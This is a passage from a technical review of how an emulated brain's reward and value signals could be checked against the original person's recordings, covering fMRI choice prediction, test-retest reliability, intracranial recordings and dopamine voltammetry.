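If signals carry a person's preferences, researchers should be able to use a scan made when the person had nothing to choose to predict their later choices. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) tested this with snacks. In the scanner, participants looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each shown three times for 2.75 seconds. They knew they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, but not that they would be asked to choose. After the scan, they made 50 choices between pairs of the snacks. Of the 35 participants, 27 kept still enough for their data to be usable.

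For each person, Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 48 of the 50 pairs and used it to predict the choices in the other two, then repeated this until they had predicted every pair. Leaving out whole pairs matters because a model fitted to brain responses to a particular snack could predict choices by identifying that snack, without using any information about value.

The method worked for just over half of the participants. For them, the models predicted 68.2% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the predicted probability of choosing an item was 10 percentage points higher, the person chose it about 8 points more often. For the other participants, fewer than 60% of the predictions were correct, which was not significantly better than guessing. While the original was still alive, planners would need to find out which group that person belonged to.

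Other attempts have had similar or weaker results. Smith and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Ifat Levy and colleagues, who located each person's value areas with a lottery task, then showed the participants DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries and predicted their later choices from activity in those areas. The success rate was slightly lower, although the test was easier because participants sometimes made real purchase decisions about the same goods during the scan. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy from activity recorded while people were choosing.

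The best of these predictions used brain areas beyond the two regions. Smith and colleagues used the whole brain, and Van der Laan and colleagues got their best results from areas involved in vision and in healthy food choices. A good prediction therefore shows that the scan contains some information about preferences, but that information might not come from a value signal in the vmPFC.

The operators of an emulation would not need a scan to learn its choices, because they could ask it to choose. They could instead use the same kind of model to compare the emulation with the original. They would fit the model to the original's recordings and then give it the emulation's synthetic signals. If the model predicted the emulation's choices about as well as it had predicted the original's, the link between signals and choices would probably have survived. If the predicted choices also matched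 those the original had made, the preferences would probably have survived too.

Such a test would be more revealing with items that the original liked much more, or much less, than most people do. Smith and colleagues found it easier to predict the average value that a group placed on a snack than one person's choices, and a model fitted to one group worked moderately well on another. An emulation with average tastes could therefore do quite well on popular snacks.

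Researchers also disagree about whether value signals appear during tasks unrelated to value. In 2009, Maël Lebreton and colleagues asked people to judge the age of paintings, faces and houses, and found that activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum still tracked how much they liked each one. In a 2015 study of 26 people, Marcus Grueschow and colleagues found that the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum tracked value during purchase decisions but not during perceptual ones. Until this is settled, the person and the emulation should do the same task with the same instructions.

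### Whether the brain codes value at all

Zheng and colleagues write that models of decision-making consistently place the calculation of value before choice. But in 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not, by default, represent value on a common scale and use it to choose. They did not dispute that activity in many regions correlates with value.

Part of their argument is about what economists mean by value. If a person's choices are consistent, an economist can describe them as if the person were maximising some quantity, but the description would fit just as well if no such quantity existed in the brain. People can also choose without computing such a quantity. A shopper might compare one feature at a time and buy the cheapest coffee that is not decaffeinated. Or a person might learn a policy, which is a tendency to take a certain action in a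 certain situation. Each time coffee turns out well, the tendency to order it grows stronger, without the brain having to store what coffee is worth.

Hayden and Niv also argued that the activity that researchers call a value signal could reflect something else that usually accompanies value. Salience is an obvious candidate. In a task with only rewards, the most valuable item is also the most salient, so researchers need penalties to separate the two.

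The evidence from penalties supports the vmPFC as a value signal more than it supports the ventral striatum. Bartra and colleagues found that parts of the striatum responded more to both larger rewards and larger penalties. In one common task, people see a cue for a possible gain or loss, then wait to press a button quickly. Of the 11 studies that reported activity rising as value fell during the wait, nine found it in the same part of the striatum. In the vmPFC, activity mostly rose with value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* tested value against salience in 18 people and found a similar pattern. The vmPFC tracked value (p = 0.022) but not salience (p = 0.29), while the ventral striatum tracked both.

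Two other findings make vmPFC activity harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues used cues that predicted pleasant, unpleasant or tasteless liquids, and found that activity in the front part of the vmPFC rose with the probability of getting any of them, including the tasteless one. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) analysed 466 experiments and found that the central vmPFC belongs both to the value network and to the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people are not concentrating on a task. A choice between a favourite food and a disliked one is easy, so a stronger vmPFC signal might partly reflect how little effort the choice took.

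Defenders of a value code have some good replies. A learned tendency to choose coffee over tea does not obviously explain why the vmPFC responds to food and money on one scale, as Levy and Glimcher found. Smith and colleagues' participants did not know they would have to choose, yet their brain activity still contained information about their preferences. Newton-Fenner and colleagues also cite studies of patients with brain damage as evidence that the vmPFC is involved in valuation. On balance, the evidence is fairly strong that vmPFC activity rises and falls with value in many tasks, but weaker that people choose by comparing those signals. If Hayden and Niv are right, matching signals could still indicate matching preferences, but they would not show that the emulation chooses in the same way as the person.

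### Attention

The expected value signal did not appear clearly in a recent experiment. Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, slowed decisions so that fMRI could follow them. Twenty people chose between two lotteries with snacks as prizes while a camera tracked their eyes. They learned about each lottery by watching sample draws, one pair every 4 to 8 seconds, and stopped when they were ready to choose, on average after about six pairs.

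The researchers expected vmPFC activity to rise with the difference in value between the two snacks on the screen. The effect was in that direction but was not significant (p = 0.062), and the striatum showed no significant effect. Contrary to the expected direction, vmPFC activity fell significantly as the sum of the differences from earlier draws grew.

The results changed when Shevlin and colleagues multiplied each snack's value by the share of time the person spent looking at it. Suppose the left snack is worth 7 and the right one 3. A person who looks left 70% of the time gets a weighted difference of 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4, while a person who looks left 30% of the time gets 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0. Activity in both the vmPFC and the striatum rose with the weighted total from earlier draws. But the striatum's activity fell as the weighted difference on the current draw rose, which nobody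 had predicted.

This is not strong evidence against a value code. Shevlin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of twenty people is small, and they measured the difference between two options, whereas many of the studies in the meta-analyses measured the value of one. It is better evidence that a value signal depends on where a person looks. If the original looked mostly at the chocolate and the emulation mostly at the crisps, their signals could differ even if their preferences were identical.

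Operators could deal with this by recording the original's eye movements and making the emulation's simulated gaze follow the same path. They should also run the task while letting the emulation look wherever it chooses, because people tend to choose what they look at longer, and a change in what the emulation looks at might be a sign that its motives had changed.

### Other options and recent trials

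The response to an item also depends on what else is on offer. A common model of this effect, divisive normalisation, divides the value of each option by the total value of all the options plus a constant:

R_A = V_A / (σ + V_A + V_B)

If σ is 5, an item worth 4 produces a response of 4/10 = 0.4 when the alternative is worth 1, but 4/20 = 0.2 when the alternative is worth 11. If the original saw the item with the poorer alternative and the emulation saw it with the better one, an unchanged preference would appear to have halved. Both therefore need to see the same sets of options, including items that nobody is likely to choose.

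Electrode recordings in monkeys show that value responses also adjust to the rewards of the last few minutes, so a middling reward produces a larger response after a run of poor ones. When people bid on snacks presented in random order, they tend to bid more for a snack if they bid a lot for the one before. The emulation should therefore see the items in the same order as the original did, with the same pauses.

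In a task with feedback, the same order is not enough, because the two histories diverge once the emulation makes a choice the original did not and sees a different outcome. Researchers could avoid this with passive viewing, or by withholding all outcomes until the end of the session, as Smith and colleagues did.

Even then, one difference in history would remain. The brain scan comes after the baseline session, so an accurate emulation would remember that session and might recognise the items. Researchers could allow for this by giving the original person the same session twice and comparing the emulation with the second recording, when the items were already familiar.

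## How stable one person's fMRI reward responses are

How closely an emulation should match the person depends on how closely the person's own recordings match each other. This agreement between repeated measurements, called test-retest reliability, is usually low for fMRI responses to reward.

### The intraclass correlation coefficient

Most studies measure test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which divides the variance in a set of measurements into two parts. One part, B, comes from lasting differences between people, because some people respond more strongly than others in every session. The other part, W, comes from changes within each person between sessions, which may be real changes in the brain or just noise in the measurement. The ICC is the share that comes from lasting differences:

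ICC = B / (B + W)

In this invented example, four people do two tasks on two days, and researchers measure the response in the ventral striatum as a percentage change in the BOLD signal.

| Person | Task A, day 1 | Task A, day 2 | Task B, day 1 | Task B, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| David | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

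Everyone's response changes by 0.1 between the two days in both tasks, but the ICC is 0.89 for task A and 0 for task B.

W is half the variance of the changes from day 1 to day 2, because each change combines two days' fluctuations. It is 0.0067 in both tasks. B is the variance of the four people's two-day averages minus W/2, because daily fluctuations alone would give the averages about that much variance. In task A, B is 0.0567 − 0.0033 = 0.0533, so the ICC is 0.0533/0.06 = 0.89. In task B, the variance of the averages is only 0.0033, the same as W/2, so the estimated variance from lasting differences is 0 and the ICC is also 0.

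Task B would still look like a success in most experiments, because everybody's ventral striatum responds strongly on both days and the group average is far above zero. Task A produces responses half as strong on average, but only those responses would help researchers tell Ana from David.

A low ICC also means that an unusual reading will probably not recur. If someone's response is one standard deviation above average in one session, the best guess for the next session is that it will be above average by the ICC times one standard deviation. The person should still stand out if the ICC is 0.9, but will probably look much like everyone else if it is 0.15.

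### Studies with two sessions

Marginal Revolution's *Is this a big uh-oh for neuroeconomics?* (2010), a post on an economics blog, quotes the summary of an early study by Fliessbach and colleagues, who scanned 25 people twice, 7 to 13 days apart, on three simple reward tasks. The tasks activated the expected regions in both sessions, but the ICCs for reward prediction, reward receipt and reward prediction errors ranged from −0.15 to 0.44 in the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex. An ICC is negative when the estimate of B falls below zero, and researchers usually treat negative values as zero. In motor areas, the same people's responses had ICCs of 0.32 to 0.73, so the scanner was probably not the main problem.

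In *Test–retest reliability of evoked BOLD signals from a cognitive–emotive fMRI test battery*, Plichta, Schwarz and colleagues (2012) also scanned 25 people twice, about two weeks apart, and found much higher reliability. Participants saw an arrow when they could win two euros by responding quickly to a flash of light. The ventral striatum's response to this prospect had an ICC of 0.55 to 0.62.

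One possible reason is that Plichta and colleagues asked participants to return in a similar state. They recorded how much each person had slept and smoked and how much coffee they had drunk before the first session, and reminded them of this before the second. Another is chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the left ventral striatum ran from 0.22 to 0.77. The ICCs were above 0.8 for the 15 women but only 0.17 and 0.30 for the ten men, which probably has more to do with the small groups than with any difference between the sexes.

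The same participants also looked at fearful and angry faces, and the results were a real example of task B. At the group level, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded strongly in both sessions, but its ICC was 0.16 on the left and about zero on the right. When the researchers left out their correction for head movement, the ICC rose above 0.4. Participants apparently moved their heads similarly in both sessions, and movement alters the fMRI signal. Even a perfect emulation would not reproduce this reliability unless its operators also simulated the movement.

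*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combines 90 experiments on many kinds of task. The average ICC was 0.397 in the 77 experiments that reported every ICC, and 0.705 in the 13 that reported only ICCs above some threshold. Elliott and colleagues regard the higher figure as inflated. They found no clear effect of the type of task, its length or the time between sessions. Regions in the cortex were more reliable than deeper ones, which suggests that responses are more stable in the vmPFC than in the ventral striatum.

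Elliott and colleagues also analysed newer scans of 45 people in the Human Connectome Project in the United States and 20 in the Dunedin Study in New Zealand. Across 11 tasks, activity in the regions the tasks were meant to activate had ICCs between 0.067 and 0.485. Measures of brain structure in the same people mostly had ICCs of around 0.9. Elliott and colleagues cite 0.9 as the recommended minimum for interpreting one person's result.

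They mainly blame the tasks. Researchers developed these tasks to produce the same response in everyone, because differences between people make a group effect harder to detect. Many standard tasks therefore resemble task B.

Prediction errors do not seem to be more stable than other reward signals. *Accounting for Dynamic Fluctuations across Time when Examining fMRI Test-Retest Reliability* (Chase, Fournier and colleagues, 2015) measured prediction errors and expected reward in the ventral striatum of 37 healthy adults, in scans about a week apart. Elliott and colleagues' meta-analysis reports an ICC of 0.28 for this study. In 2018, Hanna Keren and colleagues reported on children who were about ten at their first scan and returned after three months and again after three years. The most reliable prediction-error signal was in the right insula, for outcomes that were worse than expected.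 The striatum's prediction-error signal was less consistent, although its general response to feedback was reliable. This is a problem for checking an emulation, because the anterior insula failed the axiomatic test for a reward prediction error.

Some recent figures are better. Schlosser, Handschuh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-retest reliability of dopaminergic fPET and fMRI measures during reward processing*, tested 25 adults twice on a task with monetary gains and losses. The fMRI response in the nucleus accumbens had an ICC above 0.6 when participants learned the outcome, but only 0.40 to 0.46 when they saw the cue. The scanner also measured dopamine production with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer. At rest, the PET measure had ICCs of 0.47 to 0.66 in the accumbens and the putamen, another part of the striatum. In the loss condition, its ICCs were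 only 0.11 to 0.39. A baseline could include PET because it tracks dopamine more closely than blood oxygen does, but this would not solve the reliability problem.

Illness may make reward responses less stable. *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia* reports moderate reliability in the ventral striatum over about 90 days in healthy people but poor reliability in patients, possibly because the patients found the first session more stressful than the second. Someone whose baseline is recorded because they are dying might have a similar difficulty.

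### Analysing the same scans in 240 ways

Studies might also disagree because researchers analyse their scans differently. In *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024) tried 240 ways of analysing scans from 119 children and two groups of older teenagers and young adults (60 and 81 people). Everyone had done a version of the monetary incentive delay task, in which a cue shows how much money they can win by pressing a button quickly. They did the task twice in each session, and the average gap between sessions ranged from 14 months to three years across the three groups.

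The median ICC between sessions was 0.15 for the children and 0.21 for each of the older groups. The most favourable analyses reached only 0.34 for the children and 0.53 and 0.47 for the older groups. These figures are for individual voxels, which are noisier than whole regions, but Demidenko and colleagues also found poor reliability when they averaged over the nucleus accumbens. The group maps were far more stable, with typical correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 between sessions.

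The most important choice was what to subtract from the response to a reward cue. Part of that response is simply a reaction to seeing something on a screen, so researchers usually subtract the response to a neutral cue that offers no money. Unfortunately, subtraction also removes much of what is stable about a person, such as how strongly their blood vessels react, while keeping the noise from both measurements. If the two responses are equally variable, each has reliability R and they correlate at c, then the reliability of the difference is

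(R − c) / (1 − c)

Two responses with a reliability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 give a difference with a reliability of only 0.2.

The median ICC was roughly 0.2 higher when Demidenko and colleagues compared the reward cue with the unmodelled remainder of the task instead of a neutral cue. But that remainder could include waiting for the target and pressing the button, so the result was hard to interpret. The signal from this comparison might be reliable for reasons unrelated to money, and an emulation with an accurate visual system could reproduce it even if its motives were wrong.

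Vision and movement areas had the highest ICCs in this study. *Test retest reliability of fMRI measured brain activity* reports a similar pattern for a risk-taking task, with an average ICC of 0.17 across regions and the highest values in the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes. fMRI also tends to lose signal in the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, where the vmPFC lies, so being in the cortex may help the vmPFC less than Elliott and colleagues' general finding suggests.

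### The Night Owls Scan Club

With only two sessions, researchers can't see whether someone's response drifts, fluctuates or follows their mood. For a project called the Night Owls Scan Club, Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, scanned four people aged 22 to 26 in the evening, usually every three or four days. Of the 47 sessions completed, 44 produced usable data, between 9 and 12 per person.

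In each session, participants did two runs of two tasks. One was a monetary incentive delay task with no losses. A green circle meant they could win $3 by responding quickly to a white square, and a blue circle meant they could win nothing. The researchers adjusted the time limit so that participants succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and compared responses to the two circles.

In the other task, participants guessed whether a hidden card was above or below 5. A correct guess won $5 each for the participant and a partner, who was either a stranger or a computer, and a wrong guess cost each of them $2.50. The researchers rigged the results so that every run had 22 wins, 22 losses and 10 neutral outcomes. For this task, they compared wins with losses.

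Between the two runs of each task, participants listened to music in the scanner and thought about a happy memory. They rated their mood six times per session on a 100-point scale and their alertness twice on a nine-point scale. They also filled in a questionnaire about their mood over the previous few days.

Mattoni and colleagues measured the reward response both as average activity in the ventral striatum and with a multivariate brain reward signature, a map of how activity across the brain typically changes with reward. They correlated each person's activity map with the signature, so a high score meant that the person's whole pattern looked like a typical reward response.

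| Task | Measure | Test-retest ICC | Split-half reliability | Variance explained by mood and alertness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to win money | Ventral striatum | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.61 | 10% |
| Waiting to win money | Reward signature | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.58 | 20% |
| Winning or losing at cards | Ventral striatum | About 0 to 0.15 | 0.48 | 9% |
| Winning or losing at cards | Reward signature | About 0.35 | 0.45 | 8% |

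The ranges come from different ways of processing the scans. Some models for the ventral striatum in the card task produced no estimate because there were so few participants. For the split-half figures, the researchers randomly split each run's trials into two halves, averaged each half, and checked whether runs with a high average in one half also had a high average in the other. The last column gives the average for the four participants.

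The signature was more reliable than the ventral striatum between sessions, mainly in the card task, but not within a run. Because the score is a correlation, an error in the forward model's overall gain would not change it, but a doubling of the emulation's whole response would also go undetected. The signature also measures how typical a response is, so two people could have the same score while departing from the typical pattern in different places, and an emulation of an average human brain might score well. Correlating the emulation's map directly with the original's would be a test more specific to the person.

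Mattoni and colleagues found no significant trend in either measure across sessions. This is mildly encouraging for anyone planning a long baseline, since participants might have stopped responding after playing the same games a dozen times.

### Noise or real change

Mattoni and colleagues conclude that the low ICCs mostly reflect real change within each person. The two halves of a run agreed moderately well, which they argue would not happen if the measurements were mainly noise. The scanner was therefore picking up something consistent within a run that had changed by the next session. Mood and alertness explained part of the change.

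Four people with about 11 sessions each is a very small sample for estimating an ICC. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.7 around an ICC of 0.10. The low ICCs are believable mainly because larger studies have found them too.

The split-half and test-retest reliabilities are hard to compare because the researchers calculated the first from responses to reward trials alone, but the test-retest ICCs from the difference between two conditions. If reward and neutral responses each had a reliability of 0.61 and correlated at 0.5, the formula for the reliability of a difference would give 0.22. Much of the gap between 0.61 and 0.15 could therefore come from the subtraction, without any change in the person.

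Two halves of one run also share the same head position, scanner conditions and statistical model. Demidenko and colleagues warn that estimates from within a run depend on one another, which inflates split-half reliability. Their comparison of separate runs from the same session avoids this problem, and its median ICCs were only 0.11, 0.18 and 0.18.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much changed between sessions. If a single run has reliability r, the average of two runs has reliability 2r/(1 + r). This raises the children's 0.11 to 0.20 and the two older groups' 0.18 to 0.31, which are the ICCs we would expect between sessions if nobody had changed. The actual values were 0.15 and 0.21, so some of the stable differences between people seem to have disappeared over the years between scans. But most of the variance was already inconsistent between two runs on the same day. That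 inconsistency could reflect noise or a response that changes within an hour, but not a difference between one day and another.

The evidence on whether mood affects reward responses is also weak. Thinking about a happy memory raised people's mood by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. In the money task, the reward response then rose slightly in all four people when measured with the signature, and in three of them when measured in the ventral striatum, but the average effect was not significant on either measure. The card task showed no consistent effect. Mattoni and colleagues acknowledge that mood varied little between sessions, so the study may have missed a real effect.

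However, even useless predictors explain some variance in a small dataset. In an ordinary regression with n observations, three random predictors explain on average 3/(n − 1) of the variance, or 13% for a participant with 24 runs and 18% for one with 18. The researchers used more complicated models, but this comparison suggests that the 10% for the ventral striatum is no more than chance would produce and the 20% for the signature is not much more.

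The highest figure for any participant was 31%. With 22 runs, random predictors would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and this was the largest of 16 such figures. An April 2026 poster by Mattoni and colleagues, which lists the paper as in press, gives 15% to 37% for the money task, so the results evidently still depend on details of the analysis.

Flournoy, Bryce and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of real change in *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses*. They scanned 30 people monthly, about ten times each, during a task that involved emotion. Lasting differences between people explained almost none of the variance. Changes within people that were consistent across a session explained about half of it in the cortex and a third in deeper regions, and sleep, mood and stress all contributed. The dataset is larger, but the task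 did not involve reward, and the same doubts about consistency within a session may apply.

Together, the studies make it likely that both noise and real change lower the ICCs. For the reward response in the ventral striatum, noise probably contributes more than Mattoni and colleagues suggest.

### Predicting the response from a person's state

A response that changes with mood could still be useful for checking an emulation if it changes in a predictable way. Suppose that

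response = a + b × mood + c × alertness + noise

Researchers could estimate a, b and c from the original's baseline, then check whether the emulation's response changed by the same amount with its own mood. An emulation that always gave the original's average response would be a worse copy than one whose response varied with how it felt, as the original's did. Operators could also restore the emulation to a saved state and change only its sleepiness, which would isolate c far better than any experiment on the original.

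Such predictions would currently be poor. Explaining 20% of the variance reduces the typical error by only 11%, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89, and explaining 31% reduces it by 17%. Nobody has shown that b and c are stable in one person or that they differ much between people, so they might be no more personal than the average response.

Reward responses may also vary with time of day. In *Time of Day Differences in Neural Reward Functioning in Healthy Young Men*, Byrne, Hughes and colleagues (2017) tested volunteers at 10 a.m., 2 p.m. and 7 p.m. The left putamen responded less to reward at 2 p.m. than at the other times. They propose that people expect rewards more in the early afternoon, so the prediction error is smaller. If they are right, an emulation with its simulated body clock set to the wrong hour could respond differently from the original even if it valued the reward exactly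 as the original did. The Night Owls sessions were all in the evening, so they cannot be used to measure the size of this effect over a whole day.

Medicines are also part of a person's state. One Night Owls participant was taking sertraline, an antidepressant, and the participant with the 31% figure was taking lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* links stimulants to changes in brain connections related to arousal and reward, so some of the apparent effect of mood or alertness in that participant could have come from the drug wearing off in the evening. The baseline would need a record of every dose, and the emulation would need to simulate the drug's effects.

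For now, the size of the response to money is weak evidence that an emulation copies one person rather than another, unless researchers can average it over many sessions. Most of the reliability studies measured only that size or something close to it, and did not test more personal measures, such as the ratio between successive prediction errors or the pattern of responses to a hundred different snacks. Those might be more stable, because a constant gain cancels out of them, or less stable, because each depends on fewer trials. Researchers could find out now by scanning the same people twice on those tasks.

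## What electrodes inside the human brain have recorded about reward

Electrodes inside the skull could give a sharper baseline than fMRI, but only for patients who need brain surgery. Tong (2026), in *Emerging insights in human brain and behavior from intracranial recordings*, found 15 studies of reward published between 2009 and 2024, averaging about 12 participants each. The search was not exhaustive. Seven studies recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobe, which overlaps with the vmPFC. Only two recorded from the ventral striatum, with six patients in total.

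Researchers make three kinds of recording. Larger contacts pick up field potentials, the combined voltage of many neurons. Very fine wires pick up the firing of single neurons. Carbon fibres can work as chemical sensors, which researchers use to estimate dopamine levels.

### Value signals in field potentials

A contact on the surface of the cortex picks up activity from hundreds of thousands of neurons within a centimetre, according to *Encoding of Multiple Reward-Related Computations in Transient and Sustained High-Frequency Activity* (Saez, Lin and colleagues, 2018). A large fMRI voxel contains about as many neurons, but the contact measures their activity thousands of times faster. Slow rhythms in the voltage tend to reflect activity across distant parts of the brain. Fast activity, above roughly 50 to 70 cycles per second, mostly comes from neurons near the contact, so studies of value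 usually focus on it.

The largest study on Tong's list is *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system* (Lopez-Persem, Bastin and colleagues, 2020). Its 36 participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had implanted electrodes for up to two weeks to find the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of food one at a time and rated how much they liked each one. The researchers obtained usable signals from 3,194 sites in 77 brain regions. In 18 of those regions, fast activity tracked the ratings.

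One of these regions was the vmPFC, where activity rose with liking from about 0.8 to 1.0 seconds after the picture appeared. In the neighbouring lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the signal began at about 0.4 seconds. fMRI is too slow to detect this difference in timing. Studies using similar pictures had not found a value signal in the lateral region. The hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, tracked liking from about 0.2 seconds.

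Lopez-Persem and colleagues then tested four properties that fMRI studies had attributed to value signals. The results for the vmPFC and lateral orbitofrontal cortex together were:

- Anticipation: activity in the fifth of a second before a food appeared partly predicted how much the patient would like it (p = 0.018).
- Generality: activity tracked liking for faces and paintings as well as for food.
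- Automaticity: activity tracked liking even when patients were judging the age of a face or painting.
- Quadratic coding: activity was higher for ratings at either end of the scale than for ratings in the middle. Patients were also more confident about the extreme ratings.

The evidence for anticipation is the weakest. The effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at the 14 patients who did a longer version of the experiment, although the smaller sample may explain this. If the effect is real, a rating depends partly on the brain's activity when the picture appears. An accurate emulation could then rate a food differently from the original because its activity was different at that moment.

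These recordings may help settle whether value signals appear automatically during unrelated tasks. Patients judged ages while their brain activity was recorded. Between 0.5 and 0.75 seconds after a picture appeared, activity was lower the more they liked it, and over the next quarter of a second it was higher the more they liked it. fMRI would blend these two phases and might miss both. Lopez-Persem and colleagues suggest that such a reversal could explain why some fMRI studies found no automatic value signal.

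Comparing responses item by item can miss differences when the coding is quadratic, because two different ratings can produce the same response. For example, a site's response to a food rated v, on a scale from −10 to 10, might be 0.3v + 0.05v². These coefficients are invented, but the shape matches the finding. A food rated 2 gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and a food rated −8 gives −2.4 + 3.2 = 0.8. If the person mildly liked olives and the emulation strongly disliked them, this site would respond identically in both. A test would need sites with different mixtures of value and confidence, or a separate measure of confidence.

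The researchers pooled sites from different patients, so the main results describe a group, as in most of the fMRI studies. No electrode contacts in the sample covered the ventral striatum.

Food ratings involve no learning, but Tong describes a 2021 experiment on learning by Gueguen and colleagues with 20 epilepsy patients. In one condition, patients learned which of two symbols was more likely to win them a euro, and in the other, which was less likely to lose them one. The better symbol gave the better outcome 75% of the time. The researchers fitted a learning model to each patient's choices and used it to calculate prediction errors. Fast activity reflected both the outcome and the patient's expectation, as a prediction error signal should. The vmPFC and lateral orbitofrontal cortex signalled reward errors better, while the anterior insula and the upper outer part of the frontal lobe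 signalled punishment errors better. Recordings from a patient with contacts only in the vmPFC would therefore be a poor baseline for learning from losses.

Saez and colleagues recorded from 192 electrode contacts on the orbitofrontal cortex of ten epilepsy patients. In a single session of 15 to 20 minutes, each patient repeatedly chose between a sure prize and a gamble with stated odds. Different contacts tracked the risk of the gamble, the expected value of the chosen option, the prediction error, and regret, defined as how much more the rejected option would have paid. On average, about 21% of contacts tracked a given quantity in their fast activity, compared with 3% in the whole voltage signal.

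These signals lasted around 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. Signals about the previous trial lasted longer, about 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, but the researchers found no trace of earlier trials. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the influence of past rewards should fade gradually over several trials, but the patients knew the odds and had nothing to learn, so this result does not count against the rule. The signals about the previous trial are another reason to give the emulation the same sequence of trials as the original, even in a task where history should not matter.

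Contacts that tracked different quantities were scattered across the orbitofrontal cortex with no fine anatomical order. A forward model would have to put its virtual contact in almost exactly the right place, since a contact a centimetre away might track something else.

### The ventral striatum and single neurons

The two studies of the ventral striatum recorded from patients whose doctors were trying to treat severe depression with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers small electrical pulses. In 2009, Cohen and colleagues recorded field potentials from the nucleus accumbens of five patients as they won or lost 12 cents on each of 152 trials. The strength of a fast rhythm varied with the phase of a slower one, and this coupling carried information about reward. In 2011, Lega and colleagues recorded from one patient playing a video game and found neurons in the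 ventral striatum that responded to reward. These studies show that such recordings are possible, but are far too small to establish how one person's accumbens differs from another's.

The best sample of single neurons comes from cortex. In 2023, Aquino and colleagues recorded 436 neurons in 20 epilepsy patients, 191 of them in the vmPFC, while the patients chose between slot machines. Neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, combined several features of each machine into a single value. The calculation that leads to a choice may therefore happen partly outside the two regions that fMRI studies emphasise.

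Comparing a single neuron's activity in the person and the emulation would be very specific, but researchers would first have to find the recorded neuron in the brain map. Otherwise, they would have to compare averages over many neurons, and Aquino and colleagues recorded only about 22 per patient.

### How voltammetry estimates dopamine

Fast-scan cyclic voltammetry measures the current that flows when a changing voltage makes chemicals react at the tip of a carbon fibre. Surgeons can lower the fibre into the brain shortly before they implant a permanent stimulating electrode, while the patient is awake and can play a game.

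Researchers sweep the fibre's voltage from −0.6 volts to +1.4 volts and back at 400 volts per second, which takes 10 milliseconds. Dopamine molecules touching the fibre lose electrons as the voltage rises and regain them as it falls. Both reactions add to the current at voltages characteristic of dopamine. The fibre then rests at −0.6 volts for 90 milliseconds before the next sweep, so the method gives ten estimates per second.

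Most of the current comes from charging the surface of the fibre as the voltage changes, not from dopamine. Williams, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Photon Imaging Reveals a Power Threshold of Neuronal Activation*, explain that this background can be 1,000 times larger than the current from the chemical. A faster sweep does not solve the problem, because the background grows in direct proportion to the sweep speed, while the chemical current grows only with its square root. Doubling the speed doubles the background but raises the chemical current by only 41%.

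Researchers therefore need a statistical model to pick out the part of the current that depends on dopamine. Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016), in *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, describe the version behind the first large human study. The equipment records about 1,000 current readings per sweep. The differences between successive readings give 999 numbers, x₁ to x₉₉₉, and the model estimates dopamine as a weighted sum:

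dopamine = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉₉₉x₉₉₉

To find the weights, researchers put similar fibres in salt solutions with known amounts of dopamine. A method called the elastic net chooses the weights that minimise

(average squared error) / 2 + λ × (penalty for large or numerous weights)

Without the penalty, a model with 999 weights could fit every quirk of the training fibres and then fail on a new fibre. To choose λ, the strength of the penalty, researchers repeatedly fit the model to nine-tenths of the data and test it on the rest.

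Batten, Bang and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with neural networks in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context and value* (2024). They trained the networks on more than a million sweeps from 59 fibres and tested them on five others. The networks estimated dopamine well and distinguished it from serotonin, noradrenaline and changes in acidity.

Such tests show that a model works on new fibres in salt water, but not how accurate it is in a living brain, where nobody knows the true concentration. Lohrenz and colleagues say that the ideal calibration, with an identical fibre in identical conditions, is impossible because even the fibre used in surgery changes during the recording. They found that a model trained on one fibre could make large errors on another, so they trained each patient's model on fibres with a similar current profile. This reduces the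 error, but how much remains is unknown.

The sweeps might also make neurons fire, which would change what the fibre measures. Williams and colleagues tested this in four anaesthetised mice and found that a standard dopamine sweep, which peaks at 1.3 volts, had no detectable effect even after 30 minutes. Strong activation began only at 2.1 volts. The human sweep starts from a lower voltage and peaks slightly higher, but it probably avoids this problem.

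### Two accounts of dopamine in the striatum

*Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* (Kishida, Saez and colleagues, 2016) reports dopamine measurements from the striatum of 17 people with Parkinson's disease as they played an investment game. Patients saw a price chart, chose what share of their money to invest and then saw the price move. Most made 120 decisions. Dopamine depended on both the reward prediction error and a counterfactual error, which measures how much better or worse the outcome could have been.

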